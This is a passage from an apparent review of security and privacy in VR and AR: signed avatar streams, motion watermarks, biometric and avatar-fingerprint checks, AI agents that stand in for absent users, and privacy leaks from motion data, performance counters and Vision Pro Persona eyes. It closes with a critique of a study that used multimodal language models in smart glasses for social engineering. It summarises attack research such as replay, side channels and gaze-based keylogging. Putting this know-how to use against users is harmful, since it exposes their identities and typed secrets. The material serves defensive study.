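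Wilson and colleagues would therefore limit exact likenesses to secure spaces, such as a call between relatives or authenticated coworkers in the headset maker's own app. In public spaces, the headset would send only the altered face described earlier. Someone who copies that altered face could still deceive people who know the user only by it.

The best-documented frauds of this kind took place on ordinary video calls. *Leveraging Avatar Fingerprinting* (Pedrouzo-Rodriguez, Gomez et al., 2026) cites news reports of a finance worker who paid $25 million after a call with a fake chief financial officer. Reliable reports of similar frauds with headset avatars are hard to find, perhaps because few people use realistic avatars yet.

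The older "man-in-the-room" attack, which Vondráček, Baggili and colleagues described in 2022, involved no visible avatar. It targeted Bigscreen, an app in which people watch films and share their computer screens in virtual rooms. The attacker could enter a private room, then watch and listen to the people there. Checking the avatars would not have revealed the intruder, because every visible avatar was genuine. To prevent this attack, a service has to check and list every connection that receives the room's data, whether or not it has an avatar.

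### Signed avatar streams

A device-bound key is a secret number that never leaves a security chip in the headset. The chip signs data with this private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. HoloLens 2 has such a chip, according to Cayir and colleagues.

To sign an avatar's movements, the headset would receive a nonce, a random number that the receiver uses only once. It would sign each packet of movement data together with the nonce and a counter. The receiver would reject any packet with an invalid signature, an old nonce or a repeated counter. This would stop an attacker from altering the movements in transit or replaying a recording of an earlier session.

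A valid signature proves that a particular headset sent these data in this session, but not who is wearing it, so the flatmate in the table would pass the check. A hostile library could also falsify the tracking data before the headset signs them, unless the operating system signs them before any app can change them. Imitating Ana's gestures would not help an attacker, since the check does not depend on how she moves.

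Someone without the key has a negligible chance of forging a signature, so the practical risks are stolen keys and compromised headsets. Signing also adds little data. A common type of signature takes 64 bytes, so signing every packet at 90 packets a second adds about 46 kilobits a second. Signing nine packets together would reduce this to about 5 kilobits a second, but the receiver would have to wait almost a tenth of a second before it could check the first of the nine.

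A moderator who sees only the finished picture of an avatar never receives these signatures. Che, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *MoSign*, therefore hide the proof in the movement itself. The user shares a secret key, k, with a verifier of their choice, such as a moderator. Every ten seconds, the user's software computes a new message:

message = HMAC_k(period number, nonce, application)

HMAC is a standard function whose output nobody can predict without the key. The software keeps 30 bits of the output and adds 33 more so that the verifier can tolerate errors. It scrambles these 63 bits with the key and writes them into 256 numbers that control the style of the avatar's movements, so each bit appears about four times. The verifier reads the bits from the movements and compares them with the expected ones.

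Without the right key, about half of the 63 bits match by chance. If the verifier requires at least 47 matches, the probability of a false acceptance is about 0.006%. It rises to at most 0.018% because the verifier also tries the previous and next periods, in case the two clocks differ. In 516,096 tests with wrong keys, Che and colleagues measured a false acceptance rate of 0.016%.

The version of the verifier meant for use adds up evidence over several seconds. It accepted 99% of genuine streams under good conditions and 78% when part of the movement was missing. A recording replayed in a new session succeeded once in 10,056 trials, but replay succeeded every time when the researchers stopped renewing the mark. An attacker who could submit 64 altered versions succeeded in 1.7% of cases, so the verifier must limit the number of attempts. A recording passed on within the same session also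 works for a short time, because the verifier accepts neighbouring periods.

The mark survived conversion to video fairly well. After the researchers rendered the movements as images of a body and estimated the pose again from them, a verifier with the key recovered 81% of the bits. Without the key, recovery was no better than guessing.

But the software has to process a full ten seconds of movement before it can send any of it, a delay that makes it useless for conversation, though it would work for a recorded message. The tests also used existing motion datasets instead of people in a live session. Like a signature, the mark proves possession of a key, so anyone who steals the key can pass as its owner.

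### Credentials and provenance marks

A credential can link a key to a verified person. An issuer, such as an employer or a government office, checks someone's documents and signs a statement containing that person's name and public key. When Ana joins a meeting, her headset presents the statement and uses her private key to sign a fresh nonce. The other participants can verify that the issuer vouched for the holder of that key. A recording of an earlier login fails because its nonce is old.

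*Technologies and Security Challenges in Metaverse* (2025) distinguishes three ways to manage identities. In a centralised system, one company controls the account, as Google does with Gmail. In a federated system, several services accept the same login. In a self-sovereign system, users hold their own credentials and decide where to present them. This gives them the most control, but a user who loses their key may have no company to ask for help.

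The signature on a credential is hard to forge, so mistakes are more likely when the issuer enrols people. Biometric Update's *New deepfake tool shows why face alone is no longer proof of identity* describes JINKUSU CAM, a tool that produces live deepfakes to defeat the remote face checks of banks and cryptocurrency platforms. If an impostor deceives an issuer with such a tool, they get a valid credential that will pass every later check. In-person enrolment is slower but would prevent this fraud.

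Che and colleagues note that anonymous credentials authenticate the holder at the start of a session but cannot show that the same person produced the movements that follow. Signing the avatar stream with the credential's key would partly solve this by tying the movements to Ana's headset, but not to Ana herself.

Provenance marks record where a piece of media came from. A mark in an avatar's file or picture can show which software created the avatar or whose likeness it uses. Chapariniya, Odobez and colleagues (2026) write in *Micro-Expression-Aware Avatar Fingerprinting via Inter-Frame Feature Differencing* that the European Union's AI Act requires provenance mechanisms for synthetic faces. Such marks can help a platform trace a stolen avatar or label it as synthetic.

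Fixed marks on an avatar are weak evidence of who is using it, because a stolen avatar carries the same genuine mark. Che and colleagues compare a fixed mark on a moving body to a password broadcast continuously, which any bystander can copy. Their experiment supports the comparison, since every replay succeeded when the mark did not change.

### Motion biometrics for continuous checking

Cryptographic keys cannot detect that a flatmate has put on Ana's headset, but motion biometrics might. Motion biometrics recognises a person by how their head, hands and body move. The software records Ana's movements when she enrols and stores a summary called a template. In later sessions, it compares new movements with the template and scores how closely they match. If the score falls below a threshold, the system can ask the wearer to log in again or end the session.

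As with the sensor alarms, a stricter threshold misses fewer attackers but raises more false alarms. Researchers therefore often report the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the system wrongly rejects honest users as often as it wrongly accepts others.

Eye movements can serve the same purpose. Grandhi and Samet (2025), in *Evaluating the long-term viability of eye-tracking for continuous authentication in virtual reality*, cite an equal error rate of 1.67% for gaze recorded with a VR headset over a short period. In their own tests, they used recordings from 407 people who followed moving dots, read text, and watched videos. They trained models to identify which person produced each five-second segment. Accuracy reached 97% when the training and test data came from the same month. On recordings made 26 months later, it fell as low as 1.78% for some tasks, compared with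 about 0.25% for random guessing.

When Grandhi and Samet added the later recordings to the training data, accuracy rose above 95% again. This result probably makes updating look easier than it is, because the models were trained and tested on data from the same periods. A stricter test would be to update the models with one month's data and test them on the next month's. The test also differs from authentication, where the system only has to decide whether the wearer is Ana, and an intruder may be someone it has never encountered.

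Behaviour can change much faster than that. *Behavioral Biometrics for Automatic Detection of User Familiarity in VR* (2025) cites an eight-week study in which natural changes in people's movements weakened VR authentication. A headset could update its template after each session, but the template might then gradually adapt to an intruder's movements. Updating it only after a strong login, such as an iris check, would reduce that risk.

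Imitation is a more serious problem in social VR than on a phone, because an avatar displays its owner's movements to everyone in the room. *LABBA* (2026) lists the main attacks on behavioural biometrics: imitation, replay, theft of stored templates, movements that only just pass the threshold, and synthetic data from AI models. Cayir and colleagues describe an experiment on a system that recognised people by how they threw a virtual ball. The researchers extracted the path of the throw from ordinary video and matched it to the 3D movements the system had stored, so an attacker needed only to film the victim.

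Signing the sensor data on the headset would block replayed or synthetic movements that enter through the network, since the attacker would lack the key. It would not stop a skilled imitator who puts on Ana's headset. The equal error rate is weak evidence about that case if the researchers measured it with other people's normal movements.

### Recognising who drives a synthetic face

Another approach, avatar fingerprinting, compares a new video with earlier videos of the same avatar to estimate whether the same person is driving it. People differ in how they blink, smile and form words, and some of these differences remain visible when their movements animate another face. Prashnani, Nagano and colleagues named the task in *Avatar Fingerprinting for Authorized Use of Synthetic Talking-Head Videos* (2024). *Audio Avatar Fingerprinting* applies the idea to cloned voices.

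The method has to ignore the face's appearance, because the avatar looks the same whoever drives it. Chapariniya and colleagues do this by subtraction. If a network's description of frame t consists of a constant appearance, a, and a movement, μ_t, then for consecutive frames:

(a + μ_{t+1}) − (a + μ_t) = μ_{t+1} − μ_t

The appearance cancels out, leaving only the change. In tests with 35 people who were not in the training data, this method had an AUC of 0.877, compared with 0.853 for an earlier method based on facial landmarks. A version that used a single frame scored only 0.610, which confirms that most of the information is in the movement.

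Vahdati and colleagues check the expression codes instead of the finished video. The codes are supposed to describe only pose and expression, but they also contain traces of the sender's anatomy, such as jaw shape. The software compares these traces with the portrait sent at the start of the call. Users don't have to enrol, and the software needs about 1.3 seconds of video to reach a decision. The AUC ranged from 0.952 to 0.989 across 15 combinations of dataset and generator.

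These figures look better than they would feel in use. If the scores of honest users and impostors follow bell curves of equal width, the AUC corresponds to an equal error rate of

equal error rate = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(AUC) / √2)

where Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The last column of the table uses this assumption, so its values are only rough estimates.

| Test | AUC | Estimated equal error rate |
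|---|---|---|
| Chapariniya and colleagues, clips of 2.6 seconds | 0.877 | 21% |
| Vahdati and colleagues, average on familiar datasets | 0.971 | 9% |
| Vahdati and colleagues, unfamiliar datasets | 0.925 | 15% |
| Pedrouzo-Rodriguez and colleagues, best result | 0.952 | 12% |
| The same system on another dataset | 0.675 | 37% |

The last two rows come from the most demanding of these benchmarks. Pedrouzo-Rodriguez and colleagues created 66,069 avatar videos of 109 people with three recent generators. Their best system combined three methods and scored 0.952 when the training and test videos came from the same dataset and generator. Changing the dataset reduced this to 0.675. Changing only the generator lowered one method's AUC by 0.203. A company that updates its avatar software may therefore have to retrain the check. Training on all three generators reduced the combined system's sensitivity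 to such changes but did not eliminate it.

Some groups of users may also face more errors. For one method and generator, the AUC was 0.889 for people aged 20 to 30 and 0.696 for those aged 46 to 60. With a different method and generator, the older group had the best score. The benchmark therefore does not show a consistent disadvantage for older people, and it included few of them.

These tests used videos from studio recordings and webcam calls, where the camera films the whole face, and none involved people wearing headsets. Vahdati and colleagues report that their method works less well when hands or objects cover the face, the head turns far to one side, or the light is poor. A headset covers much of the face and films the rest from close up, so the error rates could be quite different. An avatar like Meta's planned Hologram, whose expressions come from sound alone, may reveal even less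 about how its user's face moves.

Replay is a basic weakness of avatar fingerprinting. If an attacker plays back expression data that Ana produced, the check should identify her as the driver, because the movements are hers. Adding a nonce and a signature would expose the replay. Chapariniya and colleagues also warn that an informed attacker might suppress or alter the small movements their method uses, but they did not test this.

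### What averaging several checks gains

A system that checks the wearer every 10 seconds makes 360 checks an hour. If it wrongly rejects an honest user in 1% of them, it interrupts that user 3.6 times an hour. At the 9% error rate estimated for the best average result above, it would interrupt the user about 32 times an hour.

The system can reduce interruptions by averaging several scores before it decides. Suppose that Ana's scores follow a bell curve and that the threshold stays where a single check would wrongly reject her 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, averaging n checks divides their spread by √n, so an average rarely falls far enough to cause a rejection. In practice, some errors last for a whole session, for instance because Ana is tired or is sitting instead of standing. If half of the variance is of this lasting kind, the variance of the average is

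variance = 0.5 + 0.5/n

as a share of the variance of a single check. The table compares the two cases. It assumes that each check covers the preceding 10 seconds and that the system makes one decision for each group of checks.

| Checks averaged | False alarms an hour, independent errors | False alarms an hour, half the variance lasting | Longest wait for a decision based only on the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
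| 1 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20 s |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.65 | 40 s |
| 4 | 0.0002 | 0.15 | 80 s |

With four checks and lasting errors, Ana would get one false alarm about every seven hours on average, but the alarms would be unevenly spread. She might have none for weeks and then several on a day when she has hurt her wrist. The drawback is that an intruder who takes over just after a group begins could have 80 seconds before the system makes a decision based only on the intruder's movements. That delay may be acceptable in a game, but it is long enough to approve a payment.

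The column for lasting errors is probably more realistic. Chapariniya and colleagues found that lengthening the clips from 16 to 128 frames raised the AUC from 0.813 to 0.891. The bell-curve formula predicts a rise to about 0.99 if each stretch of 16 frames provides independent evidence of equal value, so neighbouring frames evidently repeat much of the same information.

Averaging scores also makes it easier to catch intruders who typically score below the threshold. But it helps imitators who typically score above it, because an occasional low score no longer gets them rejected.

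Che and colleagues' verifier adds up evidence from overlapping two-second stretches and stops once it is strong enough to accept or reject the user, which typically took two seconds. A motion check could likewise end early when the scores are clear and continue when they are not. If a score is suspicious, a headset with eye cameras could check the wearer's iris in the background and ask for a login only if that check also fails. For payments, it would make sense to require the stronger check every time.

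### Avatars that AI agents control

Some avatars will act while their owners are away. *Who Is There With Me?* (Zhang, Nam and Kim, 2026) considers people in different time zones who miss a meeting and later enter a reconstruction of it, where AI agents play the absent participants. Others may mistake such an agent for the person it resembles. Existing login systems do not prevent this, because they control access to an account but do not show other people who or what is operating the avatar.

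Zhang, Nam and Kim propose a profile that holds patterns of a person's gaze, gesture and movement, along with texts that reflect their personality and way of speaking. When the owner is present, the system would compare their live movements with the profile before handing over control of the avatar. When the owner is absent, the agent would use the same profile to learn to move and speak like them. They hope that familiar behaviour will help others accept the avatar as a legitimate representation of its owner.

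The two purposes conflict because the better the agent imitates Ana, the more likely it is to pass a motion check based on the same profile, and the check then no longer shows whether Ana is present. A thief who copied the profile could use it to generate movements that pass the check. Convincing behaviour could also make people trust an agent that Ana never authorised. Zhang, Nam and Kim present a concept and have not built or tested a system. They acknowledge that sharing the profile increases the privacy risk, and that the movements a computer uses to identify someone may mean little to a human observer.

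Giving the agent its own key would be a more reliable way to tell it apart from Ana. She could sign a credential stating that the agent may represent her at Friday's meeting and answer questions about her report, but may not agree to anything on her behalf. The agent would sign its avatar's movements with that key, and the other headsets would label the avatar as an agent. If the agent misbehaved, Ana could revoke its credential and keep her own.

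This identifies agents that follow the rules. Proving that no agent is involved is much harder, because a person can wear the headset and repeat whatever an AI suggests. Signed sensor data and an iris check can show that someone is wearing the device, but not who chose the words. For an important decision, it may be simpler to call Ana back through another channel and ask her.

### The cost to people who use pseudonyms

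Many people have good reasons to hide their names in virtual spaces. Wilson and colleagues give the example of an Alcoholics Anonymous meeting with realistic avatars, where a malicious participant could look up the others by their faces. Requiring every avatar to show a verified name would reveal their identities without a search. It would also expose people who are avoiding a stalker or exploring an identity that their family would not accept.

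A credential does not have to reveal a name. An issuer can sign a list of facts about Ana, and her software can then prove that a valid signature covers "over 18" without revealing anything else on the list. A support group could admit people who hold a credential from a clinic without learning who they are.

A credential without a name is easier to lend, because others cannot tell that a different person is using it, although the issuer still knows whom it enrolled. If the software presents the same signature everywhere, services can also link a user's visits to one another, so the scheme needs to produce a different proof each time. But then someone whom moderators have banned could return as a stranger. One solution is to derive a fixed pseudonym from the user's secret and the name of the service. The service can recognise and ban that pseudonym, but it cannot match it with the one the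 user has on other services.

*MoSign* offers another compromise, in which a user proves to one chosen party that they are the same person as before and remains anonymous to everyone else. The chosen party holds the key, so it can link the user's sessions. It could also have produced the same marked movements itself, so it cannot use them to prove to others who the user is. This protects a pseudonymous user but makes the method unsuitable for signing a contract.

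Motion biometrics are harder to reconcile with pseudonyms. The movements that let a system recognise Ana also let others identify her against her will, which the next section discusses. Software that anonymises her movements removes the signal used to authenticate her. Zhang, Nam and Kim suggest matching movements on the user's own device and giving apps only the result. The headset could compare Ana's original movements with her template, sign a statement that the enrolled user is present, and send only anonymised movements to the room. Other people would have to trust the headset's software, and a service could reasonably refuse statements from a device in developer mode.

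## What the data streams reveal about wearers and bystanders

An avatar can nod with its user only if the headset sends the user's head movements to other people. Data that the service needs therefore also reach people and companies that may use them for other purposes. *Inferring Private Personal Attributes of Virtual Reality Users from Head and Hand Motion Data* (Nair, Rack and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual path. The headset measures the movements, an app uses them to draw the scene, and if several people share the session, a server receives the data and forwards them to the other users' devices. Software may compress or alter the data along the way, so another user usually gets less detail than the headset maker. The app and the platform can usually infer anything from the data that another user can.

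### What the makers of smart glasses collect

Smart glasses send pictures and speech to the company that runs their assistant. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews compared seven lines of AI glasses from Meta, Rokid, RayNeo, INMO, Solos, Even Realities and Halliday. According to Tech Times UK's *Smart Glasses Could Be Watching You Back* (2026), all seven ran their core AI features, including voice, translation and image analysis, in the cloud. *ClickAIXR* showed that a headset can run a small model itself, but ordinary glasses have much less room for a processor and a battery.

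Five of the seven makers did not say clearly how long they keep the data. Meta keeps some data for 30 days to a year, depending on the type, and Even Realities says it deletes voice recordings immediately.

Cybernews also counted the permissions that the glasses' phone apps can request. Meta's app had the most, 70, and Halliday's the fewest, 32. Android classes 18 of Meta's permissions as "dangerous", meaning they give access to sensitive data or functions and need the user's approval. These counts are a poor measure of privacy because they show what an app may ask for rather than what it collects. The apps rank differently by number of trackers. The INMO and Solos apps each contained six, while Meta's contained one, which Cybernews identified as an internal debugging tool.

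A wearer can at least read the privacy policy and change the settings, but a bystander has agreed to nothing. Two US senators, Ron Wyden and Ed Markey, want Meta to explain what happens to the people its glasses film and whether they can ever have the data deleted. Komando (2026) reports in *Smart glasses may be feeding your face to AI* that Meta's terms allow it to keep an image and train AI on it when a wearer asks the assistant about the scene. Employees or contractors may also look at the image. Contract workers in Kenya reportedly saw footage of people undressed, and Meta ended that contract. More than 70 people have sued, saying that workers who label AI data saw their private photos and videos.

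Wearers can turn off the storage of pictures from AI features, but Meta still keeps their voice recordings until the wearers delete them. The picture setting also affects everyone in front of the camera, who cannot tell which option the wearer chose.

### Recognising players by their movements

Motion data can identify people, even though they look harmless beside a photograph. The largest test, *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion Data* (Nair, Guo and colleagues, 2023), used recordings of 55,541 people playing Beat Saber, a VR game in which players slice approaching blocks in time with music. The players had uploaded the recordings to a public leaderboard as proof of their scores. They came from more than 40 countries and used over 20 types of device.

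The researchers trained a model on five minutes of head and hand movement from each player. They then tested it on recordings from other sessions, almost always from a different day.

| Length of the test recording | Players correctly identified |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 48.45% |
| 10 seconds | 73.20% |
| 1 minute | 92.78% |
| 100 seconds | 94.33% |

A random guess would be right about once in 55,541 attempts. Identifying one person among that many takes log₂ 55,541, or about 15.8, bits of information, where each bit halves the number of candidates. Nair, Guo and colleagues estimate that the eight most useful measurements, which mainly reflect height and arm length, supply about 12 bits, enough to tell about 4,000 people apart. The rest has to come from how people move, so a player could not avoid identification just by changing their apparent height.

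Beat Saber suits this kind of analysis unusually well because everyone performs the same few actions and practice makes each person's style more consistent. Players with at least 100 recordings were identifiable more than 99.5% of the time, while those with five or fewer were much harder to identify. Some of the signal may also come from the equipment, since Nair, Rack and colleagues could often infer the headset or controller type from the same kind of data.

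The test included no strangers, so the model only had to choose among players already on file. A real observer would first have to decide whether a person was on file. A match also only links a recording to an earlier one, and it reveals a name if the earlier recording came from a named account.

### How long a movement pattern lasts

People cannot easily change how they move, so an old recording might identify them for a long time. *Effect of Duration and Delay on the Identifiability of VR Motion* (Miller, Nair and colleagues, 2024) examines how quickly this risk fades. It uses data from 183 people who met in small groups in VR for up to eight weekly classes. They held discussions and built things, which is closer to ordinary social VR than playing a rhythm game is.

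| Training and test data | Movement tested | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Different weeks | About 5 minutes | 49.2% |
| Different weeks | Two sessions of about 25 minutes | 77.6% |
| Same sessions | About 5 minutes | 71.7% |
| Same sessions | Eight stretches of about 5 minutes | 100% |

The tests on different weeks are the relevant ones for judging whether someone could be recognised a month later. Their accuracy was well below the 94% for Beat Saber, even though the group was 300 times smaller. Guessing, however, would be right only 0.5% of the time. The model used only speeds and accelerations, so it could not measure anyone's height. An observer who added height would probably do better.

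Miller and colleagues then trained models on a single week and tested them on each of the others. They estimated that the probability that a model scored the right person above a randomly chosen other person fell from 86.3% after one week to 74.4% after seven. This decline is slow, but the estimates cover less than two months, so they do not show how well the models would identify people after several years.

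*Deep Learning for Virtual Reality User Identification* (2026) cites two other results. In a 2023 field study, identification accuracy fell from 86% to 71% over time, and its researchers concluded that the reference data need renewing about every nine months. A model by Rack and colleagues identified users with 78.5% accuracy across five different VR games. Changing games therefore offers only a little protection. This limit matters most to people who use their real name in one app and a pseudonym in another.

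### Age, income and disability

Movements can also reveal facts about someone who remains anonymous. Nair, Rack and colleagues surveyed 1,006 Beat Saber players and compared their answers with their recordings. They turned each of 50 traits into a choice between two groups, such as older and younger players, and tested equal numbers from both, so a random guess would be wrong half the time. The table gives the error rates for a selection of traits. The model used only the first 1,024 frames of each recording, roughly 7 to 17 seconds.

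| Trait | Wrong from one recording | Wrong from 100 recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 23.5% | 13.3% |
| Weight | 26.4% | 15.0% |
| Age | 35.1% | 21.7% |
| Employment status | 34.9% | 28.3% |
| Ethnicity | 40.3% | 30.0% |
| Income | 45.0% | 31.2% |
| Substance use | 44.1% | 36.0% |
| Any mental disability | 47.4% | 37.0% |
| Sex | 43.5% | 37.0% |
| Any physical disability | 45.5% | 38.0% |
| Colour blindness | 49.6% | 48.0% |

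With 100 recordings, the model predicted 41 of the 50 traits more accurately than guessing, by a statistically significant margin. If motion revealed nothing, two or three traits would pass that test by luck.

The error rates are still high, and some are lower than they would be in practice. For traits such as height, the researchers usually left out people near the middle, which makes the two groups easier to separate. The tests were also small. The one for physical disability used 100 cases, so the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 48%.

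An observer learns little about one person from a model that is wrong 38% of the time. Suppose that 10% of a game's players have a physical disability and that the model is wrong equally often about players with and without one. Of 1,000 players, it would correctly flag 62 of the 100 with a disability and wrongly flag 342 of the other 900. Only about 15% of the flagged players would have a disability. An employer who relied on the flag would mostly be wrong, which is a different harm from correctly revealing a disability. An advertiser might still find the flag useful, because disability would be about 1.5 times as common among flagged players as among all players.

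The model may not detect all these traits directly. Nair, Rack and colleagues think it probably infers marital and employment status from age, for example. The players also reported their own traits, over 80% of them were male, and all played the same game. The results are good evidence that motion data contain personal information, but the exact rates may not apply to other people or apps.

Some of these inferences are meant to help users. *Behavioral Biometrics for Automatic Detection of User Familiarity in VR* describes a system that judges from hand movements whether someone is used to VR, so that an app can offer beginners a tutorial. The system was right 92.05% of the time with hand tracking and 83.42% with controllers. An app given access to hand movements for this purpose could also use them to profile beginners.

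### Whether someone's data trained a model

A company can delete its recordings after training and still leave traces of them in the model. Models often fit the examples they learned from better than new ones. In a membership inference attack, someone who has a person's data uses this difference to work out whether the data were in the training set. The simplest test is

L(θ; x, y) < τ

Here x is the person's sensor readings and τ is a threshold. The loss L and the other symbols mean the same as in the formula for adversarial training. If the loss is unusually low, the attacker concludes that the model was trained on these readings.

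The attacker already has the readings, so they learn only that the person took part. That can be sensitive, for example if every participant was a patient at a clinic for balance disorders. Models that predict cybersickness are a plausible target because they learn from body signals such as heart rate and gaze, often recorded from few people. The model by Kundu and colleagues described earlier used recordings from 27 people, few enough that a model can easily learn the peculiarities of individuals.

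A University of Missouri team led by Khaza Anuarul Hoque tested a defence based on differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the model. CPS-VO's *Mizzou Engineering Research Highlights Security and Privacy Risks of AI* reports that the defence cut the attack success rate by over 50% without making the model perform worse. The figure is hard to interpret because CPS-VO does not give the starting rate. If success means the share of correct answers about an equal mix of participants and outsiders, guessing would be right half the time, so halving even a perfect rate would leave the attacker no better off than guessing. If it means the share of participants the attack detects, many could still be exposed.

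### What an app can learn without permission

An app on the headset can observe things that never leave the device. In *Going through the motions*, Slocum, Zhang and colleagues studied an app that runs in the background while the user types in another one. The background app cannot read the text or track the hand controllers, but it still receives head movements without any special permission, because its picture would otherwise freeze when the user turned. People's heads move very slightly as they type on a virtual keyboard, and these movements were enough to infer what they typed.

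In tests with 21 Meta Quest 2 users, the system's five best guesses included the right word 82% of the time when it was trained on other people's typing and 92% when it was trained on the victim's own. The task was easier than guessing real typing, however. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) point out in *GAZEploit* that the words came from a list of only 60, so five random guesses would include the right one 8% of the time. Making the head data less frequent or less precise did not reliably stop the attack.

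The same motion sensors also pick up faint vibrations of the face. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Your Headset Is Listening* that these vibrations can reveal speech, identity and physiological information. An app that is denied microphone access may therefore still recover some of what the user says.

A less obvious leak comes from performance counters, which developers use to diagnose slow apps. They report figures such as frame rate and memory use. Each app gets only its own figures, but all apps share the same hardware, so one app slows down when another does something demanding. An app can therefore use its counters as a side channel to infer something about what other apps are doing.

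In *It's all in your head(set)*, Zhang, Slocum and colleagues tested what a hostile app could learn from the counters on a HoloLens 2 and a Quest 2. In tests with ten volunteers, the app recognised hand gestures, voice commands and typed characters with over 90% accuracy. It could also identify which other app the user had opened. Without access to the camera, it estimated how far away a passer-by was with an average error of 10.3 cm. It could do this because the headset's workload rises when its surroundings change.

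These tests covered few possibilities. *Side-channel Inference of User Activities in AR/VR Using GPU Profiling* (2025) counts five gestures, five voice commands, ten digits and 12 apps, and judges the attack on apps infeasible on Quest headsets. Its own attack, OVRWatcher, covers 100 apps, 100 websites, 35 virtual objects and ten avatars. OVRWatcher also works with far less frequent readings, so slowing the counters would not be a sufficient defence.

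*EyeSpy* (2026) uses performance data to infer where the user is looking. Many headsets reduce computation by rendering only the part of the image the user is looking at in full detail, so the workload depends on gaze. Performance data can therefore leak some gaze information even when the headset maker withholds eye-tracking data from apps.

Zhang, Slocum and colleagues reported their findings to Microsoft, Meta and the makers of the Unity and Unreal game engines. Restricting the counters to developers' test devices would be a sensible start. Head movements are harder to restrict, since every app that draws a 3D scene needs them. A headset could stop sending them to background apps while the system keyboard is open, but the background would freeze for a few seconds.

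### Typing revealed by an avatar's eyes

Apple's Vision Pro lets people type by looking at a key and confirming with their fingers. Because gaze is sensitive, Apple kept both the eye-tracking data and the system keyboard out of reach of apps. But a Vision Pro user can also appear in video calls as a Persona, a realistic avatar that copies their eye movements. Wang, Zhan and colleagues found that other people on the call could work out what the user was typing using only a video of the avatar, with no software on the victim's headset.

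In the tests, thirty people typed during recorded Zoom meetings. The system first detected when they were typing, with about 98% accuracy. The next table shows how often it then inferred a character correctly.

| Type of text | Right on the first guess | Right within five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 38.7% | 92.1% |
| Passwords | 34.6% | 77.0% |
| Web and email addresses | 35.3% | 86.1% |
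| Passcodes | 59.1% | 73.0% |

These rates are for single characters, and whole texts are much harder to recover. The passwords had 12.4 characters on average. If errors were independent, the five guesses would include the right character at every position for only about 4% of passwords (0.77^12.4). Even then, five options for each of 12 characters would leave an attacker with 244 million possible passwords (5¹²). A computer can try them all quickly against a stolen password file, but a website that limits login attempts would stop the attack.

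Passcodes are the more serious case. The system recovered 8.3% of the six-digit codes on the first attempt, compared with a one-in-a-million chance for a random guess, and 25% within 32 attempts. Participants used only 24 different codes, so the system probably recovered six of them. It recovered 16.6% of the codes within four attempts, so a device that locked after four wrong attempts would have prevented only about a third of the successes.

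Messages are vulnerable because patterns in ordinary language help an attacker infer what is missing. The system identified 858 of the 1,215 words whose beginning and end it had found correctly. Accuracy rose by around ten percentage points as participants got used to typing with their eyes, so experienced users would be more exposed than these beginners.

The attack requires a device that tracks the eyes, shows them on a shared avatar and accepts typing by gaze. In 2024, only the Vision Pro did all three. According to MacRumors (2024), the researchers informed Apple in April 2024, and Apple fixed the problem that July in visionOS 1.3. The headset now suspends the Persona whenever the virtual keyboard is active. INCIBE's vulnerability record, *CVE-2024-40865* (2024), lists the flaw's severity as medium, at 5.3 out of 10.

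Apple's fix stops the leak at its source by hiding the Persona during typing, which is only a small nuisance for the user. It does not affect videos recorded before the update. It also covers only the system keyboard, so an app that drew its own keyboard for gaze typing would need a similar rule.

Parts of an avatar other than its eyes can also leak text. *Remote Keylogging Attacks in Multi-user VR Applications* (2024) shows that the motion data apps share to animate avatars can reveal what someone types to other participants. Suspending those data while someone types would freeze their avatar, which is more disruptive in a VR meeting than a missing face is in a video call.

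### Watching a wearer from across the room

Someone wearing a closed headset cannot see who is watching them. *Penetration Vision through Virtual Reality Headsets* (2024) describes how an attacker can use a camera in the room to identify the 360-degree video the wearer is viewing. Viewers turn their heads to follow the action, so the attacker can match these movements to known videos without seeing the screen. The method therefore works only for videos the attacker already has.

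Other attacks have recovered typing from video, sound or radio signals captured nearby. Wang, Zhan and colleagues consider these less practical than an attack through a video call, because the attacker must place equipment close to the victim. This is true in a private home, but less so in a shared office or on a train. A headset update can't stop a stranger from filming the wearer, so the best protection is a private room.

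### When the person in the glasses is the attacker

Smart glasses can also help their wearer carry out social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving away information or access. *On the Feasibility of Using MultiModal LLMs to Execute AR Social Engineering Attacks* (Bi, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AR glasses and a multimodal model could help an attacker win a stranger's trust in conversation. The attacker needed the glasses and information the target had made public, such as social media posts.

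Bi and colleagues collected 180 conversations from 60 participants in places such as coffee shops and networking events. They report that 93.3% of participants were susceptible to email phishing afterwards and that 85% were willing to take a call from the attacker.

Both figures come from a questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 5, and each percentage combines the two most favourable answers. Nobody sent participants a phishing email to see how many would click. The question behind the 93.3% asked whether they would open photo links shared by "the person", and did not mention email or any sign of fraud. Many people would say yes after a pleasant chat with that person. Answering a call from a new acquaintance is also normal, and becomes dangerous only if the person who answers then does what the caller asks.

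Participants in the study rated their experience at 3.03 out of 5 for conversation without technology, 3.33 with glasses that gave only cues about the surroundings, 4.13 with glasses that used a multimodal model, and 4.73 with the full system. So the full system made conversations more enjoyable, but Bi and colleagues report willingness to open links and take calls only for that system. Perhaps 90% would also have opened a photo link after an ordinary conversation, in which case the glasses would have added almost nothing to their willingness to do so.

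The results on trust do compare answers from before and after the conversation, but they are inconsistent. The text says 76.7% trusted the other person afterwards, while the figures in the chart add up to 93.4%. According to the chart, 55% already trusted the person beforehand, which is a lot for a stranger and suggests that the setting felt safe. The published question about trust afterwards also asks about trust "before" the conversation, which may be only a misprint but leaves some doubt about what people were answering.

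Participants alternated between attacker and target, so many must have known what the study was about when they played the target. They might have been more cautious than real victims, or more relaxed because they knew nothing bad would happen.

Bi and colleagues acknowledge what they call authenticity gaps. In 7.7% of the survey feedback, participants said the dialogue sounded artificial because it did not fit local ways of speaking. One person also noticed a slight unnaturalness caused by the system's delay. These complaints came from study participants, and a real target being asked for money might listen more critically.

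The study makes a good case that glasses can supply a stranger with topics that a target likes to talk about. It does not establish how many people would fall for a fraud as a result. A stronger experiment would obtain each target's consent to unspecified security tests, randomly assign each target to one kind of conversation, and later send everyone the same harmless test message. The difference in clicks between the groups would measure what the glasses add.

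## Privacy-preserving processing and analytics

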